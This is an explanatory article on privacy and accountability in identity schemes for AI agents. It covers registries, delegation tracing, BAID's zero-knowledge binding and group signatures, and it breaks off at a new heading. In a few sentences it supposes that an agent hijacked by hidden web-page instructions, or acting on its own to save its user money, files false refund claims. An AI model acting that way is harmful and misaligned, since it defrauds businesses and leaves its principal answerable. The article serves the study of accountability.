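# Privacy and accountability in identity schemes for autonomous AI agents

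## What an agent's identity must prove, and to whom

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks online with little step-by-step human direction. Agents buy things, send email and run code, and the services they deal with often have good reason to ask who is responsible for them. An identity scheme for agents is the set of credentials, protocols and records that lets an agent answer in a way others can check. The need is clearest after an incident, when investigators have to work out which system acted and under whose authority, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in an update on technical safeguards.

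Identity information that satisfies an investigator may also be useful to a data broker. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the traceability that an audit needs also makes it possible to track a user across unrelated services and build a sensitive profile of their behaviour. Cryptographers have worked on this conflict between accountability and privacy for human users since the 1980s, and many of the schemes engineers now propose for agents adapt their tools.

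### The parties and the two links

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and who is legally responsible for it. A *model developer* trains the underlying model, and a *deployer*, often the same company, runs it for users. An *issuer* checks a principal or an agent and gives it a credential. A *verifier* is a service, such as a shop or a clinic, that checks an agent's proof before dealing with the agent. European policy documents such as *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), call roughly the same role as the issuer an "identity provider" and the verifier a "relying party". Some schemes add an *opener*, which is one party, or several acting together, that can find out who made an anonymous proof.

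The term "principal" is used in different ways. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes agents themselves as autonomous principals, although its formal model strictly separates them from human principals. The legal sense, the person or organization an agent acts for, is the useful one here because an AI agent cannot pay damages or stand trial.

Holding a principal to account for something an agent did requires two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to the principal. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) requires that each link be verifiable independently of the other, and leaves it to a legal proceeding to join them. A shop's log of signed requests might supply the first link, and an issuer's record of who registered the agent's key would supply the second. If the shop has only the log, it knows that one agent filed every claim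 but does not know whom to sue. The registration record would give it a name, but without the log it would have no evidence that this person's agent did anything.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use "thin" identity to mean tying every AI action to a human principal. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into durable units with coherent goals, so that penalties can fall on the AI itself where no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Thick identity has no agreed technical basis yet, and the schemes that engineers have built or specified deal almost entirely with thin identity.

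Neither link has to be public. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) define identity binding as authenticating an identity and then linking it to an agent or its actions, and they stress that the identity can stay hidden from everyone except authorised parties. It can also stay hidden from everyone, with the agent revealing only that some real person is responsible for it. Similarly, He and colleagues separate association from disclosure. The main dispute between the schemes is whether that separation can hold in practice.

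### Software, instance and person

"Which agent is this?" has several possible answers. Flanagan (2026) wrote *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* after a meeting of the internet's main standards body, and complains in it that engineers have not always distinguished precisely between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Flanagan also points out that knowing which software sent a request does very little to help a service decide whether to allow it. A service can verify that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted that authority.

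*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems to aircraft. "Boeing 747" names a type, while a tail number identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history. The equivalent of the single aircraft is the *instance*, roughly one chat session with one user. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. Existing identifiers mostly don't distinguish between instances. An access token for a booking service usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that service, while a user account groups together everything one person's agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical agents.

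In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) further divide an agent's identity into the trained model, its configuration for a job, the process running on a particular machine, and the authority a principal has delegated to it. Certification is most mature for the running process. A certificate shows that one is communicating with a trusted program, but doesn't guarantee what the program will do next. Practice lags well behind this taxonomy. In survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which make it harder to tell which agent took an action even before privacy is considered.

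### Four cryptographic tools

A *digital signature* relies on a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. It uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, which links the action to the agent. To show who the holder is, an issuer can sign a separate statement, for instance that the public key belongs to the agent of a person whose passport the issuer has seen. This signed statement is the simplest kind of credential.

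*Public-key encryption* also uses two keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it. So an agent can attach its principal's name to a request in a form that the shop can store but not read.

A *commitment* is a string that an agent computes from a value and gives to a recipient. The recipient cannot learn the value from the string, and the agent cannot later pretend that the string came from a different value.

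A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond its truth. That sounds impossible until one sees an example, and the standard one, due to the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, is short. The agent has a secret number x and has published y = gˣ, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work back from y to x. To prove that it knows x, it goes through three steps with the verifier:

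1. The agent picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
3. The agent returns s = r + cx, and the verifier checks that gˢ = t · yᶜ.

Anyone who could answer two different challenges for the same t could calculate x from the two answers, so a prover who answers reliably must know x. The verifier still learns nothing about x, because it could have produced a convincing transcript by itself, choosing c and s first and then computing the t that fits. Cryptographers have extended the technique to much more complex statements, such as "I hold a valid credential from this issuer, and the locked text attached to my request contains the name on it".

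Ordinary signatures are excellent for security but bad for privacy. An issuer's signature on a credential is a unique string, so an agent that shows it to two services gives both the same identifier. In slides on the European identity wallet, cryptographers at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam describe the usual workaround, in which the issuer gives the user a batch of credentials to spread over different services. This helps prevent the services from linking the user's activity, but it adds some overhead and fails if the issuer shares information with them. In *SoK*, a survey of credentials for identity wallets, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) report that current wallet proposals still rely on ordinary signatures.

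### Unlinkability as a guessing game

The standard vocabulary comes from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010). A person is *anonymous* if an attacker cannot pick them out from the *anonymity set*, the people who might have acted. This set depends on what the attacker knows, and for any given action it can only shrink, assuming attackers forget nothing. *Pseudonymity* means using an identifier other than one's real name, which may protect a person well or hardly at all. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) defines *unlinkability* as an observer's inability to tell, with a probability high enough to be useful, whether two items are related.

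Cryptographers turn this into a game, so that they can prove things about it. *BioBind* (2026), a scheme for logging in with zero-knowledge proofs after a biometric check against duplicate enrolment, has a typical version. There are two honest holders, and the observer may watch either of them authenticate as often as it likes. It then names a fresh *scope*, the text (a site, a date, a task number) from which a holder's pseudonym is derived. A coin toss b selects one of the two, who authenticates once in that scope, and the observer makes a guess b′. Its advantage is

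|Pr[b′ = b] − ½|.

If both holders carry a stable identifier, the observer can look it up and always be right, which gives an advantage of ½, the worst possible. An observer who guesses correctly 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. A good scheme keeps the advantage so close to zero that it is useless to an observer with any feasible amount of computing power.

Other versions change what the observer sees or controls. In *STAR* (2026), a system for anonymous rate limits, the observer gets two authentications and must decide whether they come from the same user. This is closest to the everyday sense of unlinkability, which concerns whether two *presentations*, or uses of a credential, have the same holder. In *Foundations of Group Signatures*, by Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi (2003), the adversary has the secret keys of every member of the group and must determine which of two members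 signed. In *OrionLink* (2026), the adversary may create the issuer's keys itself and so control both issuing and verification. Allowing for this matters a great deal for agents, since a large platform could easily be both issuer and verifier, and a proof that assumes the two never communicate would offer little assurance in that case.

All these proofs cover only what the security game includes. *BioBind* requires that accounts, funding, timing, order and outcome look the same whichever holder is chosen. An agent that keeps paying from the same account or phrases its requests recognisably breaks that condition, even if the cryptography is sound.

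### What is particular to agents

Identity systems for people can rely on each person having only one body, but anyone with a model's weights can run copies of an agent in many places at once. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that only a tie to hardware could enforce the uniqueness of an instance. A private key kept in ordinary storage can be copied along with the agent. The instance that caused a harm may also have run for only ten minutes and no longer exist.

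Agents can also start sub-agents. The maker of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that Arbel and colleagues cite, advertises swarms of up to 100. In the system that He and colleagues describe, sub-agents can share their parent's key pair, in which case a signature identifies the cluster but not the agent within it that signed. Chan and colleagues discuss another option in *IDs for AI Systems*, which is to give each sub-agent its own identifier with a pointer to its parent. This would identify the signer, but it would also reveal the sub-agent's parent to every service.

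Because agents make so many calls, a scheme must also choose whether to record identity once per session, at every call, or on every message. He and colleagues observe that more frequent records strengthen attribution but also make the agent easier to track over time. A person might tolerate a consent screen for each disclosure, but this would be unworkable for an agent making thousands of decisions.

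Records of requests to an agent also include the user's purposes and constraints, which can only be inferred from a browsing history. A browsing history shows that someone looked at airline websites, while in Flanagan's example a traveller asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview that their employer must not hear about.

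### Four tasks, one person

Suppose Alice's agent uses four different services in one week. It books a clinic visit, applies for a job, buys a gift, and files forty false refund claims with a shop. Suppose also that an overseer can collect the records of all four services. The overseer might be a regulator or, worse, a data broker. The table compares what each service and the overseer would learn if the agent showed the same identifier everywhere and if it showed none.

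| Party | One stable identifier | No identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | The booking, Alice's name, and a number that matches her records elsewhere | The booking and a name, with no proof that the agent acts for that patient |
| Employer | The application and, if it can get the clinic's records, the visit | The application, with no proof that the applicant sent it |
| Gift shop | The order and a number that matches her records elsewhere | The order |
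| Refund shop | That all forty claims have one source, which it can block and report | Forty claims that could come from forty customers |
| Overseer | One history of all four tasks, with Alice's name on it | Four separate sets of records and no dependable route from the false claims to Alice |

A stable identifier can link Alice's tasks even if it doesn't contain her name. The clinic and the employer need her name, and once either shares its records, the identifier can be traced to her at the gift shop too. Without an identifier, her three honest tasks stay unlinked, but the refund shop has only crude defences. It can refuse all agents, or trace the refunds if they went to a bank account rather than store credit. Even knowing Alice's name would not settle who is to blame for the fraud. She may have ordered it, the agent may have come up with it while trying to save her money, or an intruder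 may have taken over the agent.

A *per-task identity*, used for one task and unlinkable to those used for others, would prevent the employer from learning about the clinic visit. Pfitzmann and Hansen described its forerunner, the transaction pseudonym, for human users. By itself it does nothing about the refund claims, for which there are three kinds of proposal. The first, in line with the "traceable identity" principle of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), would give every agent a unique, verifiable identifier, which a registry could match to Alice. The second, supported by He and colleagues among others, is anonymity that can be lifted. It would hide Alice from all four services and let a designated authority recover her name once there is evidence of fraud. The third would give nobody the power to unmask her and would limit the damage directly,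 for instance with anonymous rate limits like those of *STAR*, so that the shop could refuse the agent's fourth claim of the day without learning whose it was.

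## The case for identifying every agent

The simplest answer to Alice's forty refund claims is to give her agent one identifier, require it everywhere, and keep a record of who registered it. The shop could then block the agent by the third or fourth claim, without asking anyone's permission. But a ban only works if a replacement is hard to get. If Alice could register a new agent in a minute, the block would delay her by only a minute. Supporters therefore want to tie the identifier to a principal whose identity someone has checked, so that the ban also covers any new agent Alice registers, although she could still find someone else to register one for her.

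Honest users also benefit from the same record. A clinic might waive the deposit for an agent that has kept its last two hundred appointments, but it has no grounds to do so unless it can recognise the agent from one visit to the next.

Identifiers also help settle who pays when something goes wrong. Flanagan gives the examples of an agent that exceeds its budget, buys something its user had ruled out, or leaks confidential information during a legitimate task. The question is harder to settle when several agents are involved. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Unless some record links all three, the user cannot tell which agent was at fault.

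Identification also needs to be fast, because a misbehaving agent may still be running. With a registry, an investigator needs one lookup to find a responsible person who can stop it. If the scheme hides the principal, the investigator must first persuade whoever can lift the anonymity to do so, which could take days if a court has to agree.

Perhaps the best argument for agent identifiers is that, without them, people give agents their own passwords. The OpenID Foundation (2026), an industry body for login standards, warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that an agent's actions then look identical to its user's in every log. Investigators cannot determine which of the two was responsible. The Foundation's members report seeing this at private equity firms. Sharing her password gives Alice no more privacy, since the service sees her account either way. If the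 agent had its own identifier, she could at least show that it, and not she, had filed a claim. The argument is weaker at the gift shop, where she could otherwise have bought as a guest.

### From research proposal to official texts

Researchers argued for identifying AI agents before governments did. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues based their case on three people who lack information: a user who cannot check whether a system has a safety certificate, an investigator who does not know whom to investigate after an incident, and someone who wants a malfunctioning system shut down but does not know whom to contact. They proposed giving each instance of a system an ID, with information attached for those who deal with it. They listed privacy as a drawback, since a record that leads to a chat session can also lead to its user. They thought IDs were most warranted for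 systems that could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people. A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues included IDs in a larger set of shared systems for attributing actions, shaping how agents interact, and detecting and remedying harm.

By 2026 the idea had official backing in several countries, but none of the texts that ask for agent identifiers is binding. In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Each agent should have an identifier, as well as credentials that are narrow in scope, expire, and stay with the agent that received them. Model developers would report significant changes to a model, agent developers would build the system that issues credentials, and deployers would renew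 them when an agent changes. Cloud platforms would tie the credentials to a trusted environment so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. The Consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them from leading AI companies, so the principle has broad expert support, but it does not cover the privacy of the agent's principal.

Companies already do part of this. OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a site can tell the agent from an impostor. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not which user it was acting for. This protects Alice's privacy, but it also means the refund shop could not use the signature to single her out. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, but not an identifier that outsiders can check.

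China has gone furthest towards a registry. In guidelines from May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, calls for a central platform listing each agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A seven-part national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, provides for agent identity codes. According to Bengio and colleagues, the responsible standards committee wants codes for both the software package and each running instance. The guidelines are policy rather than statute, and GB/Z standards are guidance that companies may adopt or ignore. The platform would list only details about the agent, so an onlooker could learn little about Alice from the list alone. China has a separate system for binding agents to people anonymously. However, if Alice's agent showed the same instance code at every service,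 those services could still match their records.

In the United States, officials have so far mostly asked questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described a possible project for NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, that would aim, among other things, to link specific users to their agents. They asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or "ephemeral (e.g. task dependent)". None of these official texts comes closer to a per-task identity. None of their questions to the public concerns the privacy of the people whom agents serve, perhaps because they limited the project to agents inside enterprises, where employers can already see what their staff's agents do, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

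The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on the project. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the responses, announced on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). Fisher and Galluzzo draw on the comments in NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* and conclude that agents need "their own unique identifiers", bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. They report that enterprises and identity vendors agree.

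Companies made similar requests in a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those that asked for unique agent identities and quick ways to cancel them. Some companies have a commercial interest in agent IDs. Okta sells identity management, and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, wants to tie agents' names to domain names. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa also called for digital IDs for agents in August and said that the government had no unified system across its agencies.

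Fisher and Galluzzo also point to a serious gap in any rule that every agent must identify itself. A consumer business has little control over its customers' agents and may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially if the user has lent it a password. The rule would then bind only agents whose users chose to comply, and a business that wanted to enforce it would have to check its human customers too. Standards bodies are developing agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

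### Tracing a chain of agents

A single identifier is not enough for the business-class ticket, which passed through three agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth, the usual standard for letting software act on a user's behalf, handles one step of delegation well but not a chain of them. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (May 2026), Kühlewind asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, to consider a working group on the problem. The IETF declined on 6 July, and its public record of the decision contains no reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz updated their proposed architecture in September, and Flanagan reports that AUDIT had a session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. The architecture remains an individual draft with no formal standing, and even IETF standards are voluntary.

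In the design of Kühlewind and Birkholz, the user's software, each agent and each service record their own behaviour. The four types of record are conversations with the user, actions, delegations from one agent to another, and changes in what an agent may do. Every record carries a shared trace number, a pointer to the event before it, and the chain of delegation so far, such as "user-123, agent-42". An independent log can issue receipts for records so that nobody can later deny the records existed. An auditor who collects the records for the flight could then follow the request for a cheap fare from agent to agent and see where it became a request for business class.

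The design doesn't require anyone to trust the agents, because their accounts can be checked against the services' own records. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

### Binding Agent ID: from user to agent to code

A registry entry is only useful if the software that shows an identifier is the software that someone registered. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, point out that a signing key cannot guarantee this, since a thief who has the key can run different code under the agent's name. They also object that earlier proposals, including that of Chan and colleagues, do not tie an agent's actions to a liable human. Their system, BAID, makes the program itself part of the identity and links it to a user in three stages:

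1. **User to agent.** Alice's device photographs her face and reduces the picture to a list of 128 numbers, which BAID stores in the agent's configuration file. Before a sensitive operation the device takes a new picture. If v is the new list and w the stored one, the agent proceeds only if v·w / (‖v‖‖w‖), which measures how similar they are, reaches a set threshold.
2. **Agent to registry.** Alice proves in zero knowledge that an approved institution has checked who she is. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can quietly alter, then opens a user account for her without recording her name. She registers the agent under this account. The agent's identifier combines a commitment to its code, a fingerprint of its configuration, her user number and a readable name.
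3. **Agent to code.** When a shop asks, the agent proves in zero knowledge that the faces matched, that its configuration is the registered one, and that the registered code carried out each turn of the session. Each proof includes a check of the one before, so the last covers the whole session in order. The language model usually runs on another company's server, so the agent also proves that the model's replies really came from there.

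The agent also shows a permission that Alice has signed for the task. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and timed the proofs on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Step | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
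| Third turn | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

The shop needs little computation, but the agent's side is slow. Proving the whole session, from the face match to the third turn, took more than two and a half minutes, although the program ran for less than 20 milliseconds at each step. At these rates, a task of 100 turns would need over an hour of proving and end with a proof of about 25 MB, which might be acceptable for buying a house but hardly for buying a gift.

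Registering a user on the Ethereum blockchain used 390,325 units of gas, the measure of computing work that determines the fees users pay. Registering an agent used 507,763 units, while updating an existing agent used only 128,837. Users therefore have a financial incentive to keep one identity for a long time rather than register a new one for every task.

The proofs also have limits. The face proof shows that the comparison was done correctly, but not that the image came from a camera, so someone who had copied the stored numbers could submit them as a new picture unless the device authenticates the photograph. The proof that the registered code ran will be valid even if hidden instructions on a web page cause the model to file false claims. It would still be of some use in a dispute over liability, because it would rule out the excuse that somebody had swapped the software.

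BAID protects privacy only in part. It keeps Alice's name off the ledger, but anyone can query her account there and see a list of all her agents. Once a service learns her name, as the clinic must, that service and anyone it tells can link her name to every agent on the list.

### When services join their records

The main objection to stable identifiers in general is that they let services combine the information each of them holds about a person. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, because they are looking for affordable housing, or because they want to know whether they can afford to retire. Engineers have spent years limiting the tracking of people across websites, and a common agent identifier could undo much of that work.

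Supporters of tracing acknowledge its privacy risks. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that the identifier an auditor needs to follow a chain also lets services link a user's activities. Even without any content, the trace shows roughly how large a task was, how it was structured, and which agents had already taken part. They add that companies routinely use the same kind of data from existing tracing systems to profile accounts.

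Short-lived identifiers do not by themselves prevent tracking. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) calls for each agent to have a short-lived, unique identity tied to its current code and model. This is a security measure, meant to let operators quickly isolate an agent that an attacker has altered. The paper also calls for audit trails that tie every action to an identity. If the issuer's files link all of Alice's short-lived identities to her, anyone with access to those files and the audit trails can reassemble her history.

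One reply to the objection is to require identification only for consequential acts, where Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted. Alice's agent could then compare prices or read the news without showing an ID. This would remove a lot of needless tracking, but it would help least with sensitive activities such as visiting a clinic or applying for a job, because these are also consequential. It may also miss the refund fraud, because each of the forty claims is small and only their total is serious.

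Another reply is to use a different identifier for each service, which Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest wherever nobody needs to correlate records across services. The agent could compute its pseudonym by feeding a secret key and the service's name, which serves as the scope, into a one-way function. The refund shop would see the same pseudonym forty times and could block it, while the gift shop would see an unrelated one. This improves on a single identifier and takes very little computation. However, the clinic and the employer could still match their records by Alice's name, and all her dealings with any one service would stay linked. Neither the shop's ban nor a good reputation would carry over to other shops, so supporters of stable identifiers would lose part of what they wanted.

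The remaining reply is access control, which keeps the common identifier but restricts who can read it. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose encrypting it to specific auditors and putting only fingerprints of conversations in the shared log. The agent would have to encrypt the identifier afresh each time, because two services that received the same encrypted string could use it to match their records without decrypting it. Fresh encryption would prevent that, but it would also prevent the refund shop from recognising a repeat offender, so the shop would have to take its forty claims to the auditor. The auditor would then be an opener, and Alice's privacy would depend on when that auditor agreed to use the key.

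## The case for anonymity that can be lifted, beginning with group signatures

An auditor who can decrypt an agent's identifier on request has the power of an opener, and some researchers would build the identity scheme around that power. They argue that when a claim arrives, the refund shop needs only assurance that some identifiable person will answer for it if it turns out to be false, not Alice's name. The shop needs her name only if it wants to sue, and by then it has evidence to show the authority that decides whether to lift the anonymity. Most tasks give nobody a reason to look Alice up, as when the gift shop ships the gift and the payment clears.

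Yifan He and colleagues, who describe China's system for binding agents to people anonymously, defend this position at length. They worry mainly that platforms and trading partners can exploit a customer's identity once they have it. They have a stake in the answer. The lead author runs a company that helped develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it, and the other authors work for public bodies connected with it. But their argument doesn't depend on how well the system works, so readers can judge it separately.

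### Why a legal remedy needs a person

He and colleagues distinguish four kinds of accountability for agents. Operators or the public can observe what agents do. Agents can carry a public reputation from one deal to the next. Technical limits can prevent harmful actions. The fourth is attribution, which they define as a reliable path from an action to a specific legal person, available only through due process. Their thesis of "ex-post attribution" is that after fraud, injury or breach of contract, only attribution gives the victim a legal remedy.

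The thesis is right about observation, since the shop cannot tell from its log alone whom to sue, but attribution also requires the log. A bad reputation rating might deter Alice or warn the next shop, but it would not get the money back.

Prevention is a harder case. He and colleagues reply that no preventive system catches everything, and that attribution is for the harms that get through. True, but prevention also determines how large those harms are. If a limit holds Alice's agent to three false claims of $30 each, the shop loses $90, far less than a court case would cost. If an agent leaks a hospital's patient records, the harm is large however few requests it took, and the hospital will want someone to sue. So the thesis is most convincing for rare and serious harms. They restrict it to actions with legal consequences, but that covers both cases, since a false claim for $30 is also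 fraud.

Their list also leaves out deposits. If agents had to leave $100 with a neutral party before claiming refunds, the shop could recover up to that amount without learning whose agent had cheated it, and would need a name only if it had lost more.

A more serious problem is that anonymity takes away measures the shop could have used alone and replaces them with one that only an authority can carry out. He and colleagues call the other three kinds of accountability complementary to attribution, but they concede that their design weakens them, since neither a ban nor a reputation follows a principal from one agent to the next. Victims also cannot find out for themselves who harmed them. He and colleagues defend this as necessary for privacy, because if victims could unmask agents, so could the companies from which the scheme protects principals. That is reasonable, but in practice anyone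 who loses less than the procedure costs will have no remedy.

He and colleagues also argue that full anonymity is unrealistic. They write that no major jurisdiction allows untraceable digital finance or contracting at scale, and that international rules against money laundering have ended anonymous bank accounts. If nobody could ever trace an agent, its principal would enjoy "immunity". The comparison with banks fits an agent that moves large sums better than it fits the gift shop, because shops have always sold gifts for cash without asking for identification.

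### Group signatures

The basic cryptographic tool for this position is the *group signature*, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991. The members of a group share one public key, and each has their own private key. A verifier can check that some member signed a message, but only an opener can tell which one, or whether the same member signed two messages. Alice's agent could therefore join a group once and then sign each of its four tasks without linking them.

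Over the next decade cryptographers added requirements, often vaguely defined, such as resistance to forgery, to framing, and to members who pool their keys. In *Foundations of Group Signatures*, Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi showed that two precisely defined properties imply all the others.

A group signature scheme has *full anonymity* if an attacker cannot tell which member made a signature, even with every member's private key and the ability to have any other signature opened. Under such a scheme, a thief who copies the key of Alice's agent cannot use it to recognise the agent's earlier signatures.

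*Full traceability* means that a coalition of members cannot produce a valid signature that fails to open, or that opens to somebody outside the coalition, even if they have stolen the opener's key. Members therefore cannot frame another member who took no part in the signature.

Both definitions assume that the group never changes and that one trusted party hands out all the keys. Neither assumption suits agents, which principals create and retire all the time. In 2005 Bellare, Shi and Zhang published a sequel, also titled *Foundations of Group Signatures*, for groups that people can join at any time. Their model separates the issuer, who admits members, from the opener, and works as follows:

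1. **Join.** Alice's agent creates a personal key pair and runs a protocol with the issuer. The agent ends up with a private signing key, and the issuer enters the new member in a registration table.
2. **Sign.** The agent signs a message, such as a refund claim, with its signing key.
3. **Verify.** The shop checks the signature against the group's public key.
4. **Open.** If there is a dispute, the opener uses a secret opening key and the registration table to identify the signer, and produces a proof of the result.
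5. **Judge.** Anyone can check this proof with the help of Alice's personal public key.

Because of the judging step, a court does not have to take the opener's word that Alice's agent signed. The model has three security properties, and each holds against a different set of dishonest parties:

| Property | What it guarantees | Who may be dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody except the opener can tell who signed | The issuer and all other members |
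| Traceability | The opener can trace every valid signature to a member and prove it | Members, even if they have the opening key |
| Non-frameability | Nobody can make a judge accept an opening that names an honest member who did not sign | The issuer and the opener, even together |

Alice must therefore trust the opener with her privacy, but she does not need to trust either authority to be safe from false accusations. The shop must trust the issuer, because a dishonest issuer could admit members who do not exist.

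Sakai, Schuldt and colleagues later found a gap in this model. In *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures*, they showed that it protects honest members from blame but does not stop a dishonest member from claiming someone else's signature, which was possible in one of the most efficient schemes of the time. In an anonymous auction, for example, a losing bidder could produce a false proof that the winning bid was theirs. A signer in trouble could also pay or threaten another member to take the blame, so Alice might find somebody to confess to her refund claims. The paper proposed a further property, *opening soundness*, and achieved it with a fairly simple change to the scheme. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (Quispe, Jouvelot and Memmi, 2025) lists a version of it alongside the three older properties.

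*Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* (Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig, 2025) identifies a gap that matters more to the shop. It presents a scheme that satisfies 2005-style security definitions but lets a dishonest opener produce valid signatures that belong to no member the issuer ever admitted. The shop would then accept a refund claim for which nobody is answerable, even though the issuer was honest. If the issuer is dishonest instead, every signature may still have an opening that a judge accepts, but the person it names may never have properly joined. The paper defines three additional properties that tie signing and opening to genuine membership, and gives a construction that has all three. Designers of agent schemes should require these properties too, because the shop relies on the scheme mainly to ensure that an answerable person exists.

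### A construction from 2004

*Short Group Signatures* (Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, 2004) gives a construction simple enough to follow step by step. It uses a *pairing*, a function e that combines elements of two number systems so that e(Pᵃ, Qᵇ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ. This lets a verifier check how secret exponents are related without learning them.

**Keys.** The issuer picks a secret number z and publishes w = g₂ᶻ, where g₁ and g₂ are fixed public values. The opener has two secret numbers, k and m, and the public values u, v and h satisfy uᵏ = vᵐ = h. To admit Alice's agent, the issuer picks a random x and computes A, which is g₁ raised to the power 1/(z + x). The pair (A, x) is the agent's private key. It works as a certificate from the issuer, because nobody can feasibly make a new valid pair without knowing z. Anyone who has the pair can check it with the equation

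e(A, w · g₂ˣ) = e(g₁, g₂).

This holds because w · g₂ˣ equals g₂ᶻ⁺ˣ, and the exponent z + x cancels the 1/(z + x) in A.

**Encryption.** If the agent showed A to every service, A would be a stable identifier. Instead the agent picks two fresh random numbers, a and b, for each signature and sends

T₁ = uᵃ, T₂ = vᵇ, T₃ = A · hᵃ⁺ᵇ.

T₃ is A multiplied by a mask, and T₁ and T₂ contain what the opener needs to remove the mask. Boneh and colleagues' Decision Linear assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell the mask from a random value without the opener's secrets. If it holds, two signatures by Alice's agent look as unrelated as signatures by two different agents.

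So far, the agent could have encrypted nonsense or another member's A. It therefore adds a zero-knowledge proof that it knows numbers a, b and x such that T₁ and T₂ were made from a and b, and the value masked in T₃ forms a valid pair with x. The proof extends Schnorr's, using five random numbers instead of one r and five answers instead of one s. The agent computes the challenge c itself, rather than receiving it from the verifier, by applying a hash function (a one-way scrambling function) to the message, the three T values and the opening moves of the proof. This ties the proof to the message, so if someone changed a claim for $30 into a claim for $300, the verifier would calculate a different c and reject the signature.

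**Opening.** The opener raises T₁ to the power k, which gives uᵃᵏ = hᵃ, and T₂ to the power m, which gives hᵇ. Dividing out the mask leaves

T₃ / (T₁ᵏ · T₂ᵐ) = A · hᵃ⁺ᵇ / hᵃ⁺ᵇ = A.

The opener then looks up A in the registration table to find Alice. If only the issuer has the table, the opener cannot look up her name without the issuer's help. But every signature by her agent decrypts to the same A, so an opener with access to the services' records could still link her four tasks and learn her name if it appears in any of them.

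The signature contains three T values of 171 bits each and six numbers of 170 bits each (the challenge and the five answers), for a total of 1,533 bits, or 192 bytes, regardless of the group's size. An ordinary RSA signature of similar security takes 128 bytes. Boneh and colleagues had in mind, among other uses, cars that warn each other of emergency braking, which required signatures under 250 bytes. After some preparation, signing takes eight exponentiations and no pairings, and verifying takes six exponentiations and one pairing. BAID's proofs, which also cover the code that the agent ran, are more than a thousand times larger than these signatures.

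These figures are for security equivalent to 1024-bit RSA, which is too low today, so a current version would need longer numbers. A large quantum computer would break the scheme at any practical length.

Boneh and colleagues also prove less than full anonymity, since their proof covers an attacker who has all the members' keys but cannot request any openings. They consider this reasonable because access to opening will probably be tightly controlled. It would be less reasonable if the opener handled consumer disputes about agents every day. A dishonest shop could then submit doctored signatures as complaints and learn from the responses, an attack the proof does not cover.

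### How an issuer could frame Alice

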